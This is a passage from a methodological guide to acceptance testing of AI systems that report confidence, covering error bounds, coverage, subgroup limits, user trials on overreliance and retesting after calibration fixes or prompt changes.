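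The tester can check this with the same sample. If coverage were only 30%, the chance of finding 208 high-confidence cases among the first 625 would be about 4%, so finding them that soon is good evidence that coverage is above the minimum. A system with 40% coverage would almost always produce at least 208 in the first 625. Declined cases count as outside the band.

### Limits for groups of cases

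Even if the error rate across the band is 3%, it could be 15% for one group of customers. Before the test, the tester should name the groups that matter and set an error limit for each.

Testing several groups creates a multiple-testing problem, because each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading by chance. How the tester should handle this depends on what the office will do with the results.

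If the system must pass in every group, adding groups doesn't make a bad system more likely to pass. A system with a 5% error rate in even one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But adding groups does make a good system more likely to fail. A system with a 2% error rate in every group has about a 76% chance of passing the 208-case plan in any one group, but only about a 33% chance of passing in all four (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33).

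If the office plans to use the system only in the groups where it passes, testing more groups makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose there are ten groups, each with a true error rate of 5% and up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The tester can correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of groups, so that each group has to pass at the 0.5% level. The smallest possible plan then rises from 59 cases per group to 104.

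Demonstrating the full 5% limit in every group is often too expensive. Finding 208 high-confidence cases in each of four groups would take more than 2,000 cases in all. One compromise is to set a looser limit for individual groups. A plan that tests 103 high-confidence cases and allows up to 5 errors can demonstrate an error rate below 10%, and a system with a 2% error rate would pass it 98% of the time. If a group's error rate were just under 10%, each unchecked case would cost the office up to 5 more than checking it. If the office can't accept that loss in a small group, it should keep checking that group.

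The lower part of the high-confidence band belongs on the list of groups, because errors there can hide behind the better answers above them.

### Confident answers to unanswerable cases

The everyday sample may contain very few cases that nobody could answer from the information supplied, so these cases need their own test set and limit. The limit should apply to the share of them that the system answers with enough confidence to enter the band, because each of those answers is a confident error.

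To choose the limit, the office has to estimate how common unanswerable cases are. Suppose that a system makes 8 errors among 400 high-confidence answers, and that another 20 cases lack a fact that the answer depends on. If the system answers all 20 confidently, the high-confidence band will contain 28 errors in 420 answers, an error rate of 6.7%, and the office will lose money by skipping the checks. If it answers only 2 of them (10%) confidently, there will be 10 errors in 402 answers, or 2.5%. A limit of 10% would be enough in this example. The tester can show that the system meets this limit with the plan used for groups, which allows at most 5 confident answers to 103 unanswerable cases.

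The answerable controls also need a criterion. If the tester made the unanswerable cases by deleting a fact from ordinary ones, the originals can serve as controls. About 40% of them should fall in the high-confidence band, as in everyday work. If at least 31 of 103 controls were required to fall in that band, a system that declined everything would fail, and a system with normal coverage would fail less than 2% of the time.

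### Related cases and repeated runs

The binomial bound requires each case to be a separate random draw. If the tester picks cases at random from a complete list of last year's work, the bound is valid for that list, even if some cases resemble each other. The requirement is not met when cases arrive in batches.

Suppose the tester picks 52 suppliers at random and takes four invoices from each, 208 in all. If the system misreads one invoice from a supplier, it will probably misread the others, so four invoices from the same supplier carry less information than four unrelated ones. A standard approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per batch (here, per supplier) and ρ measures how strongly errors within a batch are correlated. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the 208 invoices carry about as much information as 208/1.9, or 109, unrelated ones. A test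 with 109 cases would allow only 1 error instead of 5. In the worst case, where each supplier's invoices are always all right or all wrong, the 208 would be equivalent to only 52 unrelated invoices, too few to pass even without an error.

Running the same cases several times does not increase the sample size. A language model with some randomness may give different answers on different runs, but five runs of 208 cases still test only 208 cases. The tester can use the extra runs to measure how much the answers vary, but not to learn about cases outside the sample. For the main criterion, the tester should count one run per case, chosen in advance, because the live system would also run each case once. If the developer could submit the best of five runs, a bad system would have up to a 23% chance of passing, depending on how much the results varied between runs.

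Adding cases after an inconclusive result also gives a bad system extra chances to pass. If the office wants to allow a second batch, it should include that in the plan from the start and divide the 5% risk of passing a bad system between the two attempts, for example by requiring a 97.5% upper confidence bound at each.

### Choosing a cut-off from the test data

The system in the running example failed at a cut-off of 95% but might pass at a stricter one. Suppose the tester splits the band and finds 200 answers with confidence of 99% or more, of which 4 are wrong. The measured error rate is 2%, and the ordinary upper bound is 4.5%, which is below the limit.

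That bound would be valid if the office had chosen 99% before the test. But a tester who tries many cut-offs and keeps the best one will sometimes pick a cut-off that did well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a method that allows for this, called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a maximum error rate, a small permitted chance δ that the guarantee will be wrong, and a set of cases with reference answers. The method then works as follows:

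1. Sort the cases by confidence and start with a cut-off in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases at or above the cut-off.
3. Calculate the exact binomial upper bound for that error rate, using δ divided by the number of cut-offs the method will try.
4. If the bound is below the maximum error rate, lower the cut-off to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, and report the final cut-off with its bound.

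Because the range halves at every step, 1,000 cases require testing only ten cut-offs. Dividing δ = 5% among them means each bound has to hold at the 0.5% level. The upper bound for 4 errors in 200 answers is then 6.2% instead of 4.5%, so the office can't justify the 99% cut-off with this evidence. It could fix the cut-off at 99% and test it on new cases, where the ordinary bound would apply. But only 20% of cases reach 99%, so the system would still fall short of the 30% minimum coverage.

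The guarantee doesn't depend on calibration. The method uses confidence only to rank the cases, so it can find a safe cut-off even for a badly overconfident system, as long as the most confident answers are usually right. If confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, the final bound may be far from the requested error rate, so the tester should check the bound before accepting the cut-off.

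Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, using an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate. They chose each cut-off with about 5,000 pictures and tested it on another 5,000, with δ set at 0.1%. When they set the error limit at 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The error rate on the new pictures stayed below the bound for all six limits they tried.

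These results came from new pictures of the same kind as the old ones, and the guarantee covers only that situation. It would not cover an office that chose its cut-off using one hospital's scans and then applied it at another. It also covers only the average over all accepted cases, so the office would still need separate limits for groups.

### What US defence guidance asks for

Testers can take much of this procedure from official guidance, but they may have to supply the figures themselves. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, lists training a model repeatedly until it reaches the required performance as something testing may include, but leaves that level of performance to each system's requirements process.

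The manual requires that independent test cases not appear in the data developers used for training, validation or their own tests, and it bars testers from sharing the cases with developers. It recommends that the independent set represent real operations, but also include new kinds of examples and allow for faulty inputs. An office that follows this advice should still apply its cost-based limit only to the everyday cases.

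The section on classifiers in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains accuracy, precision and recall, but no measure of calibration. Precision is the share of positive outputs that are right, so for software that acts on every positive output, precision is one minus the error rate that the main criterion limits. The section says that some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable for real missions, but does not specify them.

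The guidebook also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they leave open whether the system has to match the best human or the average one. A criterion such as "no more overconfident than our staff" has the same problem. To use it, an office would first have to measure its staff's overconfidence on the same cases as the system's and decide which staff to compare with the system.

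A percentage of the dataset is a poor guide to how many cases an acceptance test needs, although the guidebook describes setting aside 10% to 30% for testing as common practice. If the office had 1,000 cases and set aside 10%, about 40 of the 100 test cases would fall in the high-confidence band. Even if the system got all 40 right, the upper bound on its error rate in that band would be 7.2%, so no result could show that it meets a 5% limit.

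The guidebook touches on confidence in its summary of a separate testing framework from the department's chief AI office. In that framework, testers compare the accuracy and uncertainty of a system's information with what its users need under different operating conditions. This is close to a calibration test, although the summary gives no limit for the difference.

The guidebook also summarises the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the summary, testers identify the risks of a particular use, link measures of the model's performance to the success of the task, and report the results to the people who weigh risks against benefits. Deriving an error limit from r/L is one way to make that link. The summary doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

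An office testing a language model has to adapt this advice, because the manual does not apply to generative AI and the Department of Defense leaves the details of testing generative AI systems to later editions of the guidebook.

### A complete set of criteria for the example

The plan below combines the criteria for the office in the running example. Before adopting it, the office should calculate how often a good system would pass. If the true rate of errors or confident answers were 2% in every part of the plan, and coverage were 40%, the system would meet all the criteria about 70% of the time. Replacing the 208-case plan with the 336-case plan would raise the pass rate to about 86%.

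1. **System under test.** The tester uses the model version, prompt and settings that the office will use. The software acts without a check on every answer with a confidence of 95% or more, and these answers form the high-confidence band.
2. **Error rate.** The tester draws cases at random from the past 12 months until 208 fall in the band. No more than 5 of the 208 answers may be wrong.
3. **Coverage.** The 208 answers must appear within the first 625 cases drawn. Declined cases and replies that the software cannot read count as cases outside the band.
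4. **Groups.** The tester draws further random cases until there are 103 answers in each of two groups: those with a confidence from 95% to just under 98%, and high-confidence answers on cases from the office's newest branch. No more than 5 answers in each group may be wrong.
5. **Unanswerable cases.** The tester deletes one deciding fact from each of 103 ordinary cases. No more than 5 of the resulting answers may fall in the band. At least 31 of the answers to the 103 original cases must fall in it.
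6. **Runs.** Each case counts once, and the tester uses the first run.
7. **Reference answers.** Two experts decide the right answer to every case in items 2 and 4 without seeing the system's answer. A third expert settles disagreements.
8. **Decision.** The system passes only if it meets every limit in items 2 to 5. If it misses any of them, the office continues to check every answer. Nobody may change the cut-off, the groups or the number of cases after seeing the errors.

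## Testing the system together with its users

In many offices, a person reads each AI answer before deciding, and the cost calculations so far have mostly assumed that this check catches every error. Testing the model alone cannot show whether that is true. Users may notice a confident error because it contradicts something they know, or accept it because the system seems sure. A trial with users measures how many of these errors they miss.

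The system in the running example made too many errors to use unchecked, but the office might still want to use it to advise staff, who would decide every case.

### Designing the trial

The trial compares people who decide alone with people who see the system's answer, either on its own or with its confidence shown in different ways.

1. Recruit participants from the people who will use the system, with the same range of experience.
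2. Choose closed cases with checked reference answers and save the system's real answers to them. Give each participant a fixed number of known confident errors, and state that rate in the test report.
3. Divide the participants at random into four groups. One group decides alone, one sees only the system's answer, one also sees a percentage, and one sees the confidence expressed in words.
4. Let participants accept the answer, choose another, or withhold a decision and refer the case to a specialist.
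5. Record each decision, the participant's own confidence, the time taken and any sources opened.
6. Give no feedback during the trial unless the job provides it. Afterwards, tell participants which answers were wrong.

The known errors should be errors the system made, because one that a tester invents may be easier to spot. The tester can collect these errors during the model test and give different ones to different participants, so that the result doesn't depend on one or two cases.

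In some trials, users make a decision before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. This shows directly who changed their mind, but it makes people commit to an answer first, which they may not do in daily use. It also requires a control group that takes a second look without the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI output and changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%. The study had no such control group, so some of these changes may have come from looking twice.

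The test setting matters too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' click rate on sources was 63.8% in one study but 25.8% in another, an online experiment with a prepared answer. Most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, but a doctor in a live consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives. The office should therefore run its trial in the software that staff will use, with the usual sources and time limits.

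### How many errors to plant

Confident errors are rare in a good system. Suppose each participant sees 40 cases, 16 of them with high-confidence answers. If 5% of those answers are wrong, the average participant will see fewer than one confident error, and the trial will provide little evidence of how people respond to such errors.

Planting more errors solves this problem but can make participants unusually wary. Li and Steyvers found that people revise their trust in an AI as they see it succeed and fail. A participant who notices three wrong answers in the first ten will probably check the eleventh more carefully than they would in daily work, where errors are rarer. The trial would then underestimate how often users follow confident errors.

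Participants' wariness depends on whether they notice the errors. If they can't check the answers and get no feedback, even a very high error rate may not make them wary, as the film experiments below show.

A run of correct answers can increase users' trust in a system. In one mammogram experiment, researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Participants may have trusted this system more than they would have trusted one that made errors from the start.

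None of the trials described here compared different rates of planted errors, so there is no established safe rate. The most cautious approach is to plant one or two errors per person and recruit more people. With two errors each, 50 participants provide 100 decisions about confident errors. If the budget allows, a second group could see twice as many errors, which would show whether the rate changes behaviour.

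### Measuring reliance

The tester should measure how often users follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. These rates should be calculated separately for each level of displayed confidence, because showing confidence can make users more careful with low-confidence answers and less careful with high-confidence ones. The tester should also count withheld decisions separately, since a user who refers a case has neither followed the advice nor replaced it.

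Users can agree with the system without being influenced by its advice. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants who never saw the AI's answers still gave the same answers 58.4% of the time. The tester should therefore compare each agreement rate with how often the group working without the system gives the same answers on the same cases.

When participants decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice, the tester can count helpful and harmful changes. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points.

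Finally, testers should compare the accuracy of the joint decision with that of the users alone or the system alone, whichever is higher. Beating unaided users is not enough if the system would have done better without them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who had an AI's predictions reached 49.8% accuracy, well below the AI's own past accuracy of about 76%.

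### A worked example

Suppose the office puts 25 staff in each group and gives each person 40 yes-or-no cases. The system gives high confidence for 16 of its answers, and 2 of those are wrong. Of the other 24 answers, 7 are wrong. The 12.5% error rate among the high-confidence answers is close to the 12% found in the model test, so the office doesn't need to plant extra errors.

The table shows the 1,000 decisions made by the group that saw percentages.

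| Displayed confidence | Advice | Decisions | Followed | Chose the other answer | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Right | 350 | 336 | 7 | 7 |
| 95% or more | Wrong | 50 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Below 95% | Right | 425 | 340 | 34 | 51 |
| Below 95% | Wrong | 175 | 70 | 70 | 35 |

Staff followed wrong advice 70% of the time when it was given with high confidence and 40% of the time when it was given with lower confidence. They replaced correct advice with a wrong answer 2% of the time at high confidence and 8% at lower confidence.

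With the system, the staff made 756 right decisions and 146 wrong ones in total, and withheld 98. Suppose the staff working alone made 700 right decisions and 180 wrong ones, and withheld 120. If a specialist settles every withheld case correctly, the final accuracy is 85.4% with the system and 82.0% without it. The system alone gets 77.5% right, so the joint decision is more accurate than that of either the staff or the system alone.

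But the system made staff worse at the cases where it was confidently wrong. Staff working alone got 15 of the 50 decisions on these cases wrong, while those who saw percentages got 35 wrong.

Comparison with the answer-only group shows the effect of the percentages. Suppose that group followed 56% of the wrong advice at both levels of confidence, which is 28 of 50 high-confidence errors and 98 of 175 lower-confidence ones. The percentages then reduced the total number of wrong answers followed from 126 to 105 but increased the number of confident errors followed from 28 to 35, an increase that a single rate for all cases would not show.

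The office can also use these figures to decide whether a staff review is worth paying for. In the 1,000 cases of the running example, the high-confidence band contains 48 errors and 352 right answers. If staff follow 70% of the errors, they prevent about 14, which saves 1,440. But they also replace 2% of the right answers with wrong ones, which costs about 700. Reviewing all 400 cases at 5 each would therefore cost 2,000, plus the cost of any referrals, and reduce the cost of errors by only about 740.

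### Advice that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) deliberately gave people bad advice in five experiments with 3,132 participants, described in their preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people decline any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

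In the first experiment, people working alone withheld an answer on 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI did so on 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right alone and 9.2% with access to the AI. Access to the AI must therefore have led people to answer some questions wrongly that they would have got right alone, as well as encouraging them to guess. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

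Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment design, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among those with access to the AI, the share of withheld answers rose from 2% to 8% and accuracy from 11% to 16%. They still lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while paid participants without the AI lost about half a cent. In another experiment, showing the advice automatically did not remove the effect on withheld answers.

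#### What the choice of questions can show

The researchers used questions that the model nearly always got wrong, which let them separate the effect of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The results show that a wrong answer can stop people from admitting that they don't know, even when declining is easy and carries no penalty, and that a high error rate doesn't necessarily make people wary. Participants in one unpaid group asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions.

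The experiments cannot show how often AI is wrong in ordinary use or whether access to it lowers accuracy overall. It is also unclear whether the number of withheld answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right. In that case, fewer withheld answers might be an improvement.

Marcoccia and colleagues show in their preprint that participants' reliance on the model was harmful on these questions, but they don't show that it was unreasonable. They argue that the effect cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was so poor. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and following a tool that had served them well elsewhere may have seemed reasonable. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* notes that the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

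The main lesson for an office is to let trial participants withhold a decision, because forcing everyone to answer would hide this effect.

### Hedged wording

Kim and colleagues tested whether phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people more careful. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers attributed to a fictional search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated the answers in 2023, and half were wrong. For some participants, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person or in a general form such as "It's not clear, but...".

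| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, mainly because people followed fewer wrong answers. General hedges did not improve accuracy significantly. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

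These results are hard to apply directly because the AI was 50% accurate. Without hedges, the AI raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at any error rate, access to the AI would help overall once its accuracy exceeded 31.7/(10.6 + 31.7), or about 75%. But people may trust a more accurate system more and so follow a larger share of its errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the system's low accuracy and frequent, poorly calibrated hedges may have affected their results.

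A confident error comes without a hedge, so its wording gives users no reason to doubt it. When the system with general hedges gave a wrong answer without one, people were right only 32.8% of the time, almost the same as in the group that never saw hedges. With first-person hedges, the figure was 43.6%, so seeing some answers hedged that way may have made people more careful with the unhedged ones.

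Small changes in wording can also affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". An office should therefore test the exact phrases its system uses. In its design guidance, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

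### Confidence displays that did not help

Showing users a model's confidence doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. Those who saw a single uncertainty score for each response got 61.7% right, compared with 65.7% for those who saw none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score also made people less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that overconfident scores and the difficulty of the questions may explain the lack of improvement.

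Experts can also follow wrong advice even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task, and that the quality of the AI's explanation substantially changed the effect of its confidence.

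High trust ratings don't show that a display helps its users. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a test in which nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These changes are good if the physicians still found the AI's errors, but dangerous if they missed more of them. A tester would need to compare their decisions on correct and incorrect outlines to find out.

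### Trials with professionals

Wrong advice can greatly reduce even experienced professionals' accuracy, though experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would follow a real system's errors.

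The dermatologists described earlier had the opposite problem. They rarely switched to the AI's advice, even when it was right. An office can't assume that its experts will behave like either group.

Misleading AI advice can also harm users' decisions more than correct advice helps them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Testers should therefore report results separately by users' level of experience.

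AI can also make it harder for people to tell when they are wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* found that AI raised observers' confidence in both their right and wrong assessments of tooth decay. Confidence became a less useful sign of being right among students and general dentists, while dental radiologists kept a clearer distinction between right and wrong assessments. If users decide which cases to refer, they are unlikely to refer those where they feel sure of a wrong decision.

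### Acceptance criteria for the user trial

The office can calculate the largest share of confident errors that staff can follow before review stops being worthwhile. In the high-confidence band of the running example, 12% of answers are wrong. If staff stop a share d of these errors, each review saves an average of 0.12 × d × 100 = 12d. If they also replace 2% of the right answers with wrong ones, this adds an average cost of 0.88 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.76. The review itself costs 5, so it is worthwhile only if 12d is greater than 5 + 1.76 = 6.76. Staff would therefore have to stop at least 56% of the errors and could follow no more than about 44%.

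The percentage group followed 70% of the wrong advice, so it failed. Under the binomial method described earlier, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit only if staff follow wrong advice in at most 15 of the 50 decisions. But each person makes two of these decisions, so the office should plan for a larger trial, as with several invoices from one supplier.

| What to limit | Criterion for the office |
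|---|---|
| Confident errors followed | Below 44%, with an upper confidence bound below that figure |
| Right advice rejected at high confidence | No more than 2%, as the first limit assumes |
| Joint accuracy | Higher than both staff alone and the system alone |
| Confidence display | Fewer confident errors followed than with the answer alone, without more right advice rejected |
| Withheld decisions on unanswerable cases | At least as common as among staff working alone |

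The office should set these limits before the trial and apply the joint-accuracy criterion to new and experienced staff separately. If only the confidence display fails, the office can show the answer without it, as long as the answer-only group meets the other criteria.

Published evidence doesn't support a universal number for any of these limits, because the trials used different tasks, people and error rates, and many used prepared advice in a single session. The 44% limit comes from the office's costs and error rate, so it would change with either. There is also little basis for choosing how much better the decisions of users and the system together should be than those of the better of the two alone. The office has to decide what improvement would justify the cost of the system, then recruit enough people for the test to detect it.

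## Retesting after a fix, an update or a change of use

When a system fails its test, the developer usually tries to fix it by rescaling its confidence figures, raising the threshold for unchecked use, changing the prompt or training the model to predict its own accuracy. These fixes change different things, so they need different retests. A system that passed may also need a retest if its model, cases or users change.

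### Rescaling the confidence figures

Rescaling replaces each confidence figure with another according to a fixed formula. Two standard formulas start from the log-odds of the confidence c, which are z = ln(c/(1 − c)):

Platt scaling: new confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Temperature scaling: new confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 moves every confidence figure towards 50%. For example, a confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. Setting T = 2 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. The new odds are 7 to 1, a confidence of 7/8, or 87.5%.

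When there are more than two options, temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then divides each result by the sum of the results. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as working from the model's raw scores, so a developer who can see only the probabilities can still use the method.

A program finds the values of T, or of a and b, that best fit a set of cases with known outcomes. If every answer in the running example had its band's mean confidence, the best values would be about T = 1.8 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.48 and b = 0.20 for Platt scaling.

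| Confidence band | Accuracy | Original confidence | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 56% | 58% | 54% | 59% |
| 65–80% | 67% | 73% | 63% | 66% |
| 80–95% | 78% | 88% | 75% | 76% |
| 95–100% | 88% | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Neither formula can lower a confidence of exactly 100%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. This matters for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 100% on most questions in Dai and Wang's study. The developer could instead replace each confidence level the model often states with the accuracy measured at that level.

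Rescaling can work very well on familiar cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of a 100-category image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible formula with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.5%, because it fitted the chance details of a small set of cases. The researchers assumed that the fitting and test cases came from the same source, so these results don't show how well a correction works on shifted data.

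#### What rescaling does to the office's workload

If the developer relabels the top band as 88%, all 400 of its cases fall below the 95% threshold, so the office checks everything, as in the earlier cost comparison. The system would pass a retest that measured only calibration, although its coverage had fallen from 40% to zero. The retest therefore also has to measure coverage and the error rate of any answers still above the threshold.

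#### Why rescaling cannot improve discrimination

Rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can't change the AUC. For example, if a wrong answer has 98% confidence and a right one has 88%, temperature scaling with T = 1.8 lowers these figures to 90% and 75%, but the wrong answer still ranks higher.

The office also can't find a safer group of answers by setting a new threshold on the rescaled figures. Any new threshold will select the same answers as some threshold on the original figures. The 400 most confident answers are the same as before, with the same 48 errors.

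Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose the answer in one case has 60% confidence and three other options share the remaining 40% equally, while the answer in another case has 58% and a single rival has 42%. With T = 2, the first answer falls to 41% and the second to 54%, so the second now ranks higher. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also note that isotonic regression can change the AUC, because it can give the same confidence to cases that previously had different values. The tester should recalculate the AUC after applying either method.

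#### Keeping the fitting cases out of the retest

A correction will look better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. Suppose a band has a true accuracy of 88%, but the developer has only 50 cases from it and the system happens to get 47 of them right, so the developer relabels the band as 94%. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is zero on those 50 cases, but the system will be overconfident by 6 points on new ones. A band with 88% accuracy would produce 47 or more right answers out of 50 about 13% of the time.

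The danger is greatest when the fitting set contains no errors. Mattei and Loureiro explain that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which pushes every confidence figure towards certainty. A system with 88% accuracy would get 20 out of 20 cases right about 8% of the time, and temperature scaling fitted to those cases would make it more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that the correction can never raise confidence.

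The developer can use the cases from the failed test to fit the correction, since everyone has already seen their results. The retest then needs a new random sample.

### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold doesn't change the answers or their confidence, but fewer answers meet it. The office would need to test the 99% threshold considered earlier, for example, on new cases. At 20% coverage, it would need about 1,040 cases to find the 208 high-confidence answers in its test plan. Even if the system passed, its coverage would be below the 30% minimum.

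A higher threshold also helps little if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the average confidence of six models ranged from about 62% to 88%, but their confidence in an individual answer barely predicted whether it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so raising the threshold could increase the error rate among the accepted answers. The task was unusual, and the same models may do better on others.

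Because of these differences between models, an office also can't keep its old confidence threshold when it changes models. On that task, an office using a threshold of 80% would have accepted most of DeepSeek V4's answers, whose average confidence was 88%, but only a minority of Claude Fable 5's, whose average was 68%.

### Changing the prompt

A new prompt can change both the answers and the confidence, so rescaled figures from the old prompt may no longer apply. Even a harmless-looking change to the confidence request can move cases across the threshold. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to rate them again. In one new prompt they asked for the probability that the answer was right, and in another for the probability that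 it was wrong.

The confidence figures changed by an average of 4 to 8 points, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. If the same share crossed the threshold in the running example, 40 to 90 of its 1,000 cases would switch between checked and unchecked, even though no answer had changed. The study is small, with only eight or nine errors per model, so its evidence that wording matters is stronger than its evidence for any particular wording.

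Calibration can also depend on whether the prompt asks for confidence along with the answer or in a separate request. When DeepSeek Flash rated its answers in a separate request, its average confidence was 78%, but 91% of the answers were right. Its ratings were much better calibrated when it gave them with its answers. Miao and Ungar recommend separate requests for the small models they studied, so a developer has to try both.

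The tester can start by running the old and new prompts on the same cases to see how many right answers became wrong, how many cases crossed the threshold and whether the system now declines more often. If the developer uses these results to improve the prompt, the final retest needs cases that the developer hasn't seen.

### Training the model to predict its accuracy

Unlike order-preserving rescaling, training can improve discrimination, because it can give a model new information about which of its answers are likely to be right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics left out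 of the training.

The comparison is complicated because the researchers asked the untrained models for a percentage but read the trained models' predictions from an added component. The training also made the models unable to answer questions, so a live system would need one copy to answer and another to predict accuracy.

#### Accuracy and consistency

The more important finding concerns what the trained confidence measured. Yax and colleagues compared it with two properties of each answer. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how strongly the model favoured any option, right or wrong:

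consistency = 1 − H/ln M, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here M is the number of options, and p is the probability the model gives each one. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always chooses the same option. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less familiar questions it followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For example, when a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions was tested on medical topics outside its training, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option.

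Arithmetic gave the opposite result. When the researchers trained the same model on arithmetic and tested it on easy multiplication, its confidence had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy. The training set included easy addition and harder multiplication but not easy multiplication, so the test was still close to what the model had trained on. Across the ten models, those trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when tested on science or medical questions.

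Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it does on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. On other questions it can rely only on the strength of its own preference, and a false belief can be as strong as a true one. They conclude that errors a model makes very consistently "may not be detectable from the inside".

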